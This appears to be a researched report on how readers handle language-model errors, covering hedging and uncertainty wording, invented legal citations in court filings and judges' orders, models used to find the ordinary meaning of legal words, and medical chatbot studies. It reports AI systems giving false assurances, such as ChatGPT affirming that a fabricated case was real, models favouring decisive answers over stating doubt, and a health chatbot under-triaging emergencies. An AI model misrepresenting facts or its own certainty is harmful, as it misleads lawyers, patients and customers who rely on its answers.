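The experiment by Kim and colleagues gives the objection some support. People with the AI got fewer answers right and took an average of 2.13 minutes per question, compared with 1.57 minutes for people without it. But the AI was designed to be wrong half the time, and people who used it also had to answer extra questions about its replies, which may explain part of the difference in time. By contrast, Sohn, Hong and Park, in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, cite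 a 2025 comparison in which people using ChatGPT were as likely to reach correct answers as people using Google, and were faster.

The objection is strongest against checking every answer equally thoroughly. Under the rule above, a user would leave many low-stakes answers unchecked and spend the time on the few where an error would have serious consequences. If an error in any of a task's answers would have serious consequences, and checking them takes longer than doing the work by hand, it is sensible not to use the model for that task.

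Organisations can make the mistake of counting all the time a model saves and allowing none for checking its output. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that even skilled professionals may accept plausible errors when they lack the time or resources to evaluate them.

### Ways to state the remaining doubt

Some doubt usually remains whether or not a writer checks an answer, and the next reader needs to know about it. Suppose a chatbot says that a bridge opened in 1987, and past tests suggest that such answers are right about 70% of the time. The writer could pass on this doubt in several ways.

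| Form | Example | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | "1987, about 70% likely" | Readers can use it to decide whether to check | It looks exact even if nobody has tested it |
| Word | "Probably 1987" | It is quick and natural to read | Readers attach different probabilities to it |
| Range | "Between 1985 and 1988" | It suits dates and amounts | It may be too wide to use |
| Alternatives | "1987, or else 1986" | It shows what a check has to settle | The right answer may not be listed |
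| Abstention | "I could not establish the year" | It cannot give the reader a wrong year | It hides the evidence for 1987 |

Doubt is most useful as a number when the reader has to decide whether a check is worth the effort, provided the writer explains where the number came from. "Seven of ten replies gave 1987" describes how consistently the model answers, while "70% of such answers have proved right" describes how accurate it is. Kim and colleagues note, however, that even experts often misinterpret numerical probabilities, and that people tend to prefer words.

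Abstaining is better when a wrong answer would be worse than no answer, as it is under the scoring rule that penalises errors. If a wrong answer would do little harm, "probably 1987" is more useful to the reader than no answer.

Writers can also combine these forms, and it often helps to add a short note on what someone has checked, such as "1987, according to a chatbot; not yet compared with the city archive." Without such a note, the doubt is easily lost when someone copies the date into another document.

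### What "likely" means to a model and to a reader

People have long disagreed about how probable "likely" or "possible" is, and language models differ from people in how they use such words. Kejriwal (2026), in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, describes research on this that he and two colleagues published in the journal npj Complexity. He writes that a model might use "likely" for a probability of 80%, while a human reader takes it to mean about 65%.

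*When “Probably” Isn’t Enough*, Ballon's account published by Kejriwal's institute, describes how the researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama models and the Chinese model ERNIE-4.0 to assign probabilities to 17 common phrases in dozens of scenarios. For 13 of the phrases, the models' numbers differed from people's by more than chance would explain. The gap was small for phrases such as "almost certain" and largest for those in the middle of the scale. GPT-3.5 was sometimes closer to human readers than the more advanced GPT-4.

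With "likely", this mismatch would make readers too doubtful, since they would take the word to mean 65% when the model's figure was 80%. With "unlikely", it could falsely reassure them, as in Kejriwal's example of an AI assistant that tells a doctor a side effect is "unlikely" but uses the word for a much higher probability than the doctor has in mind.

A model can also change the meaning of someone else's words. Ballon imagines a doctor who writes that serious side effects from a vaccine are "unlikely", meaning a 1% or 2% chance. An AI assistant polishes her message, which now warns of a "meaningful risk", and the patient hesitates to have the vaccine.

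These results concern the numbers that models give when researchers ask what a phrase means. They don't show that a model has calculated a probability of 80% whenever it writes "likely" in an ordinary answer.

The models in that study are old, but newer ones show the same pattern more mildly. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) tested 11 expressions on 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and compared the results with human averages from 20 earlier studies. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and agreed with them about "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They rated the other expressions somewhat higher than people did. The biggest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people. The word is a poor choice for any writer, because some people take it to mean a chance near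 zero and others one near 50%.

Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model used the words consistently. They gave it a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked in a new query what number that word meant. GPT-5.5's second number was off by 4.5 points on average and Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.6. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 was off by 15 points and GPT-5.4 nano by 27, which is worse than the average error of 25 from always answering 50%.

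The human averages in this test date from long before chatbots, and the test used single expressions without context, which can matter a good deal. Petridis and colleagues cite work by Belem and colleagues in which models gave the same phrase a higher probability when it was attached to a statement they rated as true. People showed this bias too, but much less.

A hedge that readers would understand can't help them if the model leaves it out. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research by Ulmer and colleagues in which models tended to give helpful, decisive replies rather than express doubt. It also cites Jackson and colleagues, who found that models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious, which may be when readers need them most.

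Adding a number to a word that expresses probability, as in "likely (about 70%)", removes most of the ambiguity. Kejriwal suggests that AI systems do the same or ask users what they mean by a vague term.

### How hedges change what readers do

The experiment by Kim and colleagues is the best-known test of hedged answers. In September 2023, 404 people in the United States each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any sources they liked. One group had no AI. The others saw answers the researchers had collected from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, half of them right and half wrong.

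For two of the groups, the researchers added a hedge to a random half of the answers. One group saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but", and the other saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but". The table gives the percentage of questions each group answered correctly.

| Group | All questions | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI without hedges | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
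| AI with impersonal hedges | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |

First-person hedges raised people's overall accuracy by about 9 points, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong answers. The gain from impersonal hedges was smaller and could be due to chance. On questions the AI got wrong, people who saw first-person hedges still did much worse than people who had no AI.

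The first-person hedges also seem to have made people more careful with answers that had no hedge. When the AI's answer was wrong and had no hedge, people who had seen first-person hedges on other answers were right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% for people who never saw a hedge. The impersonal hedges did not have this effect.

Hedges also make people less likely to accept correct answers. In the group with impersonal hedges, people's accuracy fell from 94.8% without a hedge to 83.1% with one on questions the AI got right, and rose from 32.8% to 48.0% on questions it got wrong. For an AI that is right half the time, the gain slightly exceeds the loss. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right 90% of the time, hedging every answer would lower their accuracy by about 9 points. This projection is rough, because Kim and colleagues treated the breakdown as exploratory and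 people may react differently to a more accurate system.

Random hedges helped in this experiment largely because the AI was unreliable. With a more reliable model, hedges need to appear mainly on the doubtful answers, as in the wording that Steyvers and colleagues tested, which was matched to the model's confidence.

First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 without hedges), which may discourage companies from adding them. Readers can also misunderstand hedges. Most participants who saw them thought they meant that the AI could not answer that particular question, but a few thought they were there to avoid legal liability.

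In a later pilot study, Sohn and colleagues added "I'm not sure" to some of a chatbot's answers, and the share of answers for which participants opened the source rose from 30% to 70%. Participants who opened the source accepted the answer 58% of the time when the source supported it and 16% of the time when the source was unrelated. However, only six people took part. The averages also imply that participants who didn't open the source accepted nearly every answer with an unrelated source but only about 62% of those with a supporting one, although they couldn't have known which was which. Given these problems, the result justifies a larger study but little else.

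### Disclaimers, highlighting and answering first

A hedge applies to one answer, whereas the standing disclaimer that many chatbots show applies to all of them. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compares such a disclaimer with two other ways of making people more careful. The 400 participants each answered two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars. They then answered again after seeing advice from GPT-4o that the researchers had arranged to be of mixed quality.

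One group saw plain advice, and another saw the same advice followed by a reminder to verify it. A third group saw coloured highlighting on tokens to which the model had given a probability below about 61%, with a stronger colour below about 37%. The last group saw an argument or calculation without the answer, which they had to work out themselves.

For cases where the advice differed from a participant's first answer, the researchers divided how often people followed good advice by how often they followed bad advice. The disclaimer reliably improved this ratio on the logic questions, and no other method reliably improved it on either task. Highlighting and unstated answers helped people reject bad advice on the logic questions, but people also seemed to follow good advice less often. The unstated answers took considerably more time.

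None of the methods reliably changed how many questions people got right. Across all groups, accuracy on the logic questions rose from 36.0% before the model's advice to 46.1% after it. It would have reached 62.1% if people had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the model's. In some conditions, people gained more confidence after following bad advice or rejecting good advice than after making the right choice.

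Some organisations ask people to write down an answer before they see the machine's. This should make a disagreement easier to notice, and Bo and colleagues cite earlier research in which delays and other friction made people think harder about an AI's advice. Their own experiment can't show whether answering first helps, because every participant did it. But participants still followed a good deal of bad advice, so answering first is not enough. The same was true in the persuasion experiments by Jones and colleagues, where participants also answered before talking to the model.

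The disclaimer's effect may not last in everyday use. Participants typically finished in under ten minutes and saw the reminder only four times, while a regular chatbot user may see it thousands of times. Research on alarm fatigue has found that people learn to ignore warnings that are usually unfounded. Bo and colleagues therefore suggest varying the wording of disclaimers or showing them only where errors are especially common. The second option requires first measuring how often the model is wrong on each kind of question.

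## Legal work: invented authorities and unstable readings

Courts follow earlier decisions, so a legal brief cites the decisions that support its arguments. A citation lists the parties' names, a volume number, a series of law reports, a page, a court and a year in a fixed format. A language model can produce a citation in that format whether or not a decision appears on the cited page, but someone with access to the reports can usually check within minutes.

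Lawyers and judges also ask models what a word in a statute or contract ordinarily means. They can't settle that question by checking a law report alone, and a reader who gets one fluent definition may never learn that the word has another reasonable reading.

### Mata v. Avianca

UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) calls Mata v. Avianca the first high-profile instance of a lawyer using invented authorities in a brief. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury. In 2023 his lawyers filed a brief in a New York federal court that cited at least six decisions ChatGPT had made up, complete with quotations.

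One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, tried to check by asking ChatGPT whether Varghese v. China Southern Airlines was a real case. It replied that it was and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main legal databases. A search of either one would not have found the case. When the court asked for copies of the decisions, the lawyers filed texts that ChatGPT had also generated.

*AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions, records that Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. Castel punished them both for the original error and for standing by the cases after others had questioned them.

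Charlotin also lists two similar cases that came before Mata. A Brazilian electoral court fined a lawyer in April 2023 over a filing partly written by ChatGPT, and an Australian appeal from May 2023 relied on fictitious authorities.

### Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue

Two years later, Steven Feldman, a lawyer who knew about Mata, made similar errors in three filings. He was defending Affable Avenue, one of several businesses that the toy company Flycatcher had sued for trademark infringement and unfair competition. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Judge Katherine Polk Failla traced how Feldman prepared each filing.

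| Filing in 2025 | Error | What Feldman said he relied on | What would have exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief, 20 June | 14 of 60 cited cases did not exist | Searches by case name, other decisions citing the case, three rounds of AI review | Looking up each volume and page and reading the decision |
| Response to the judge, 11 July | A quotation from Mata that is not in Mata | The AI program NotebookLM, to confirm his references | Searching the Mata opinion for the quoted words |
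| Proposed reply, 8 August | Himmelstein v. Comcast, with a citation to cases that do not exist | A spreadsheet of citations and a saved copy of the case he meant | Opening the cited page, which belongs to a criminal appeal |

Feldman described his methods under oath. For the June brief, he drew on his own files, Google Scholar and vLex, a research service with AI features. When vLex displayed a full citation inside another decision, he trusted it. He also often checked a case by typing its name into Google Scholar or looking for a later decision that cited it. He then ran arguments through vLex, used a citation checker called Paxton AI, and had an AI program check the brief again. He admitted he had not fully checked the citations himself.

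Failla accepted that AI had invented the cases, but she rejected as incoherent his claim that the automated checks had introduced errors he mistook for corrections. His own account is therefore the only evidence for the three rounds of review. She added that he would have broken the rules even if his whole account were true, because a lawyer must read the cases he cites.

None of these checks could reliably expose an invented case. A search by name can find a different case with a similar name, and a later decision shows only how another court read the earlier one. A program may raise no warning because it can't detect the error. Feldman complained that his tools had not flagged the inaccuracies.

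He could have used Westlaw or Lexis at a bar association library, but he said he didn't have time to go. Checking a small random sample would probably have been enough to reveal the problem. Since 14 of the 60 cases were false, five lookups would have had a 75% chance of finding at least one, and ten lookups a 95% chance.

Two days after Feldman filed the brief, Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, sent him a list of at least 13 cases that did not exist and eight real ones that did not contain the words quoted from them. Feldman asked MacMull to check a corrected draft, but MacMull refused and told the court.

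Feldman's response to Judge Failla included a passage about the scribes of Ashurbanipal, in a style quite unlike his other letters. The contrast led her to look more closely, and a Google search showed that his supposed quotation from Mata came from a law firm's article about the case.

The error in the August filing was odder, since Feldman and the other lawyers had already cited the Himmelstein case correctly. To prove that his new citation was real, he sent the court a screenshot of search results. The screenshot showed a case with a similar name but a different volume and page, and it concerned credit reporting, which was unrelated to his argument.

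On 5 February 2026, Failla struck out Affable's filings and entered default judgment against it, so Affable lost without a ruling on its defence. She left the amount of damages for later. National Law Review (2026) reports that on 9 October she also ordered Feldman to pay MacMull $38,877.59 in fees and costs. MacMull had asked for $43,086.59, but Failla cut the fees by 10%, largely because Feldman practised alone and had limited means.

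### What the database counts

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases worldwide by 23 November 2026. The total was 2,184 on 10 October. A case normally qualifies if a court or tribunal has found or implied that a party relied on material an AI had invented. Charlotin also includes some decisions involving unconfirmed allegations of AI use.

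The total does not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI. The 2,334 cases would be about 0.23% of one million such filings, but only about 0.02% of ten million. The total also leaves out false citations that nobody noticed or that no court discussed in a decision, and a single case can contain one invented citation or dozens.

Not every entry records a punishment or a lawyer's mistake. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries on 12 October. Of these, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Only 116 of the 587 were marked as involving a professional sanction. The database does not name the AI tool in most of the lawyers' cases.

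British figures need similar care. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) attributes 64% of its 100 entries to people without a lawyer and 18% to lawyers or their firms, with the rest mixed or unclear. Some entries are only suspected AI errors.

Charlotin and Lee differ on how serious the problem is. Lee expected better technology to have largely solved it by now and says he was wrong. Charlotin thinks there are few cases, all things considered. His counts fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, which he attributes mainly to better models and tools.

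His explanation has some outside support. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes an analysis, reported by Nature, in which researchers retested 20 models for flaws described in earlier publications. The newer models almost never cited nonexistent academic sources. The analysis had not been peer reviewed and did not concern law.

Wider use of AI makes the decline more impressive. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If use is rising while cases fall, the share of filings with invented citations has probably fallen too.

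But the recent counts are incomplete. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, while Charlotin had logged only 117 for the fourth quarter. If he assigns cases to quarters by the date of the decision, at least 33 of the new entries were older decisions, and he may add more. Courts may also miss subtler errors. A judge who only confirms that a case exists will not notice that it fails to support the argument. HalluHard found that this kind of error remained common with web search.

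### Research tools built for lawyers

Legal database publishers sell AI tools that search for relevant documents before answering. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether searching first prevents errors by putting just over 200 questions to Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters tools and GPT-4, which had no legal database to search. Some questions covered general research, the law of particular places and times, or simple facts about cases, and others contained false premises that a good answer should correct.

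The researchers marked the answers by hand, counting an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of questions, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%, and GPT-4 on 43%.

These percentages do not measure how often the tools invented cases. In one answer, Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" test for abortion laws, although the Supreme Court had overruled the decision that established it. A lawyer who looked up that decision would have confirmed that it existed, but would also have needed to check whether it was still good law.

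A low hallucination rate also did not make a tool useful. Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI on hallucinations but gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions, while Lexis+ AI answered about 65% correctly. Thomson Reuters objected that its own tests, based on how customers use its research tool, showed about 90% accuracy. Both results could be right, because Magesh and colleagues deliberately included questions likely to cause errors. They also tested 2024 products, so their percentages should not be applied to current versions.

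Later tests have been more favourable. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues had 127 law students do legal tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview, with Vincent AI (a vLex product that retrieves legal sources) or without AI. Both tools improved the students' work on most tasks. Work done with o1-preview contained more hallucinations than work done without AI, while work done with Vincent AI contained about as many.

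In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI compared three specialist legal tools and ChatGPT with lawyers on about 200 research questions. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. Despite the higher average, users still have to find the AI products' wrong answers. The products also differed from those that Magesh and colleagues had tested, so comparing the two sets of results doesn't show whether any one tool improved.

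Errors from specialist tools have also reached the courts. In United States v. Farris, decided by the federal Sixth Circuit appeals court on 3 April 2026, a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel. Vaquill reports that the court warned the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers." The case shows that lawyers still need to read the source even when the tool's supplier is respected, but one admission isn't enough to estimate how often CoCounsel errs.

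### Errors in judges' own orders

Judges have issued orders with the same kinds of errors. In July 2025, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and universities. *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026) reports that the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case and two defendants who had not been sued.

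Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, lists further errors: a citation to an appeal decision that did not exist, invented extracts from the law, and statements by fictitious people. The judge said that a law clerk had used a generative AI tool and that the court should never have published the draft. He called the errors clerical and maintained that they had not affected his legal reasoning.

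A lawyer could have noticed these errors without any special database, because the court's own file listed the parties and the text of the law was public. A clerk could have compared the draft with both.

On 22 October 2026, the Fifth Circuit appeals court set aside a later order that had also blocked the law, and sent the case to a different judge. Overley (2026), in *'Grave Errors': 5th Circ. Boots Judge After AI 'Botch Job'*, quotes the court's description of "sloppy edicts" full of "falsehoods and fabrications". Besides objecting to the AI errors, the court found that Wingate had ignored and manipulated the governing law.

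It is less clear how much the tool influenced the decision itself. According to News From The States, a lawyer named McDuff told the appeals judges that AI had not told Wingate to grant the order. McDuff may well be right, but a judge who makes his own decision can still reach the wrong result if he relies on invented facts.

Dechert also describes an Oklahoma judge who admitted using ChatGPT for research and citing two nonexistent cases in an order he drafted. These two incidents confirm that judges make such errors, but they are too few to show how common the errors are.

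### Asking a model for the ordinary meaning

American judges often give the words of a statute or contract their ordinary meaning, roughly what a competent reader would take them to mean. They usually consult dictionaries to find it, and some search large collections of text for examples of how people use a word. Kevin Newsom, a judge on the Eleventh Circuit appeals court, has proposed adding language models to these methods.

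Newsom first consulted language models in Snell v. United Specialty Insurance (2024). A family had sued a builder over an injury on an in-ground trampoline he had installed, and his insurer had refused to defend him. The policy covered "landscaping", and the parties disagreed over whether installing the trampoline counted. Newsom found the dictionaries unhelpful, so he asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard, and both replied that it could. The court decided the case on another ground, so the chatbots' answers did not affect the result.

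Newsom argues that models learn from vast amounts of everyday writing, the kind of language that a judge looking for a word's ordinary meaning wants to understand. In his view, they can also use context to distinguish, for example, a "bat" in a cave from one in a baseball game. He adds that judges and litigants can use them cheaply, without hiring a linguistics expert, and can publish their questions so that others can repeat them.

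He acknowledged that models hallucinate, that their training data may underrepresent some communities, and that lawyers might look for questions that produce the answer they want. He therefore proposed using models as one aid among several, not letting them decide cases. *Generative Interpretation* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2024) makes a similar case for contracts, where a cheap estimate of what the parties meant could spare them an expensive dispute.

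In United States v. Deleon (2024), Newsom tested whether the answers were stable. A robber had pointed a gun at a cashier, and the sentence depended partly on whether he had "physically restrained" the cashier. Dictionaries define the two words separately but not the phrase. Newsom asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each for the phrase's ordinary meaning. The 30 replies varied in length and wording but shared a core meaning, and he compared the variation to how different people would explain the same phrase.

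Repeating the question was better than asking it once, but the replies show only that these models defined the phrase consistently when he asked in those words. People can accept that definition and still disagree about whether someone who never touches the cashier restrains them. The models also learned from much of the same text, so the 30 replies are not 30 independent pieces of evidence.

### How well the readings hold up

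*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), by Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, is the most direct reply to these proposals. It argues that a method of interpretation must be consistent enough to trust and must measure what its users claim it measures, and that language models currently meet neither requirement. The three scholars re-examined experiments by supporters of the method and found the results fragile and often arbitrary.

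Choi (2025), in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*, also found that models' judgements about legal language depended heavily on how he worded the question, how he converted the output into an answer and how developers had trained the model. A judge with a preferred result could therefore try several wordings and report only the one that produced it. Newsom publishes his question, which helps, but readers also need to know about any other questions he tried.

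*Not Ready for the Bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) also found that changing the format of a question could reverse a model's conclusion. The correlation between the models' answers and people's was only weak to moderate. Ordinary meaning depends on how people understand the words, so even an answer that a model gives consistently does not help establish it if most readers would disagree.

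Better prompts do less to answer the objection about what models measure. Choi found that post-training could move a model's judgements away from predictions based on actual language use. A chatbot's definition therefore mixes evidence about usage with the effects of a company's training choices.

Instability is not always a defect, because an honest adviser might hesitate over a close case. The disputes Blair-Stanek and Van Durme used were close ones, on which appeal judges had split. If a model named each side the winner in half of its replies, a lawyer who read them all would see that the case was close, but one who asked only once would get just a winner and an argument for that side.

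### When a word has two readings

Some legal scholars and computer scientists call a related problem ambiguity collapse. A word has several legitimate meanings, but the model's answer relies on one, and the reader isn't shown that there were others. Decoding alone can cause this. If a model gives 60% probability to one reading of a contract and 40% to another, greedy decoding always produces the first, and the reader never sees the second.

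Ten replies sampled at temperature 1 would all match less than 1% of the time, which would reveal the disagreement. But post-training can make probabilities more extreme. If it had the same effect here as a temperature of 0.25, the split would become about 84% to 16%, and ten replies would all match about one time in six. Someone who asked the question repeatedly might then wrongly conclude that ordinary readers agree.

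In law, whether a text has two reasonable readings can decide who wins. Many American courts allow outside evidence about a contract's meaning only if the wording is ambiguous. If an insurance policy is still ambiguous after that evidence, they usually adopt the reading that favors the customer, because the insurer wrote the policy. A model that confidently gives only the insurer's reading could therefore hide the ambiguity that entitles the customer to win.

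Judges also have to choose one reading, and dictionaries can be used just as selectively. But a judge normally hears both sides and gives reasons, and the decision can be appealed. A lawyer can partly imitate this by asking the model for the best argument for each reading, or by phrasing the question neutrally in several ways. The answers can reveal arguments the lawyer had missed, but they are poor evidence of which reading most people would adopt, because a model told to find two readings may produce a second one that nobody would accept.

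### Who bears the loss

In Flycatcher, Failla found that Feldman had acted in bad faith, but his client, Affable, lost the case. American courts generally hold clients responsible for their lawyers' actions in a case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests that Affable's likely remedy is to sue Feldman for malpractice. Affable would then have to pay for another case, and the court had already reduced the fee award against Feldman because of his limited means.

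Lawyers lose money, reputation and sometimes the right to practise over such errors. In the American lawyers' cases with a recorded sum, Vaquill found a median of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204.38. In Lnu v. Blanche (2026), the Ninth Circuit appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It added that they might have received a lighter penalty if they had admitted using AI and apologised when they corrected the filing.

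Opponents often have to find the errors. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* notes that opposing counsel found the false citations in both Flycatcher and an earlier New York case, LeTennier. MacMull recovered most of what he asked for, but only after a court found bad faith and he made a separate application. An opponent without a lawyer may not know how to look up a case, and may give up a good claim because of a decision that does not exist.

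Courts lose time too, and when a judge makes the error, everyone who depends on the court's decisions can suffer. In the Mississippi case, the parties litigated for more than a year before a judge whom the appeals court then removed. News From The States reports that judges face little accountability for such errors compared with the lawyers they punish.

A company can also be liable for false statements its chatbot makes to customers. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother's death. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Its reply linked to a page stating that the airline did not give the reduction after travel, and Air Canada refused his claim.

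Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and had no reason to suspect that one part of the site was less accurate than another. Air Canada had to pay him C$812.02, including interest and fees.

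Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so the answer may have come from a fixed script, although the case is often described as one about AI hallucination. The source of the answer did not affect liability, because the tribunal asked whether the company had taken reasonable care to be accurate. The ruling is a small-claims decision and does not bind other courts, and a customer who had read the correct page or seen a clear warning might not win.

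### Old duties and new errors

Many judges and lawyers see false citations as ordinary failures of professional duty. The duty to read a case before citing it is much older than ChatGPT, and a lawyer who copied an invented case from a colleague's notes without checking it would breach the same duty. Failla did not object to Feldman's use of AI, but she wrote that the safeguards he presented as new were what most lawyers call legal research.

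The LiveVideo litigation, another New York case, fits this view. One filing still contained a line from an AI tool offering a more coherent version of the text. The lawyer had also let other people file documents under his name. National Law Review concludes that the fault lay in failing to check the filings, and that the signs of AI were evidence of that failure. The court awarded the other side $85,056 in June 2026.

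This account rightly holds lawyers responsible for trusting a fluent answer, but it is less convincing as an explanation of why so many have done so. Vaquill's count of American cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 by October 2026. Charlotin only began collecting cases in 2025, so he may have missed some early ones, but lawyers are unlikely to have become that much more careless in three years. Carelessness that used to risk a citation to a weak or outdated case can, with a language model, produce a dozen detailed decisions that never existed.

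Professional duties also don't cover the largest group in the database, people who represent themselves. They must not mislead a court, but they have no legal training and may not have access to Westlaw or Lexis. Warning them to verify citations will help little unless they know how to do it and can do it for free. Hicks describes free tools from the Free Law Project, a non-profit, that compare citations with real court records. These tools can expose an invented case, but someone still has to read a real case to know whether it supports the argument.

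The duty to check works least well for interpretation. A judge can read every case, publish every prompt and still wrongly assume that the definition a model usually gives is the way people use the word. Dictionaries and the rest of the statute or contract may reveal another reading, and a survey can test how ordinary readers understand the phrase, but none of these is as quick or decisive as looking up a citation.

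## Medical use: advice to patients and advice to doctors

A patient has no quick way to check whether a headache is dangerous, whereas a lawyer can look up a doubtful citation within minutes. The patient may find out only after a scan, or after the illness has got worse. Doctors are better able to judge a chatbot's answer, but they also often have to act before the diagnosis is certain.

Most experiments on medical advice use written cases instead of real patients, so they can measure how often people make mistakes but not how many of those mistakes would injure a patient. Case reports describe real injuries one at a time, so they don't show how common such injuries are. Only studies that compare groups of real patients can measure harm directly, and there are few of them.

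### What gets lost between chatbot and patient

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. In late 2024, 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom each worked through one or two of ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They imagined being the patient, chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions that influenced their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

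The researchers randomly assigned people to a control group or to one of three models: GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant a web search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave every scenario directly to each model 60 times.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
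|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

People who used the models did much worse than the models had done alone. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher in the control group, which implies that it named one in somewhat under half of its responses. The groups did not differ reliably in their choice of action, and all tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

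About 26 percentage points were lost before the model named a relevant condition, because it had to rely on what people told it. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 users began with incomplete information, and only seven of them mentioned further symptoms later. Some models also gave too much weight to a minor detail, such as the words "Saudi Arabia".

At least another 34 points were lost because many participants left a relevant condition out of their final answer after the model had named it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct. Participants would have done almost as well by picking at random from the model's suggestions. One explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". Steyvers and colleagues had found the same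 weakness with exam questions, where readers could barely tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones.

Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care. The messages weren't identical, so the difference in advice could have come from the wording or from the random sampling of tokens. Neither participant could have known that a very similar message had produced the opposite advice.

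Developers sometimes test medical chatbots with another model in the role of the patient. When Bean and colleagues did this, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and their scores on individual scenarios were unrelated to real people's scores. A company that relied on such a test could therefore miss most of the problem.

The models are now old, the scenarios covered mostly familiar conditions, and nobody in the experiment was ill or frightened. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests but say it is unclear whether their users would benefit. In a shorter online summary, they conclude that people are better off with web searches or their own judgement. The results support this for naming a condition, but show no reliable difference for deciding what to do, which matters more to a patient's safety.

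### Wrong advice and missed emergencies

In the Oxford experiment, the model often had the right answer, but the user failed to get it or use it. Readers can also believe advice that is wrong. In a 2025 NEJM AI experiment, Shruthi Shekar and colleagues showed 300 people answers to medical questions. Doctors on an online health platform wrote some of the answers, and GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, generated the others. Physicians had rated the generated answers as high or low in accuracy.

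Participants could not reliably tell the doctors' answers from the model's. They found the model's inaccurate answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' and said they were likely to follow them. They only reported what they would do, so the experiment is evidence about their beliefs, not about injuries.

A 2026 study in Nature Medicine tested the advice given by ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI launched that January. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues gave it 60 cases written by clinicians, varied the details of each to produce 960 replies, and compared the urgency it recommended with doctors' judgement. In 52% of the replies about emergencies, the service recommended less urgent care than the patient needed.

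ChatGPT Health recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions. But it sometimes advised people with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, to seek medical care within 24 to 48 hours. In borderline cases, its advice also tended to be less urgent when the description mentioned a friend or relative playing down the symptoms.

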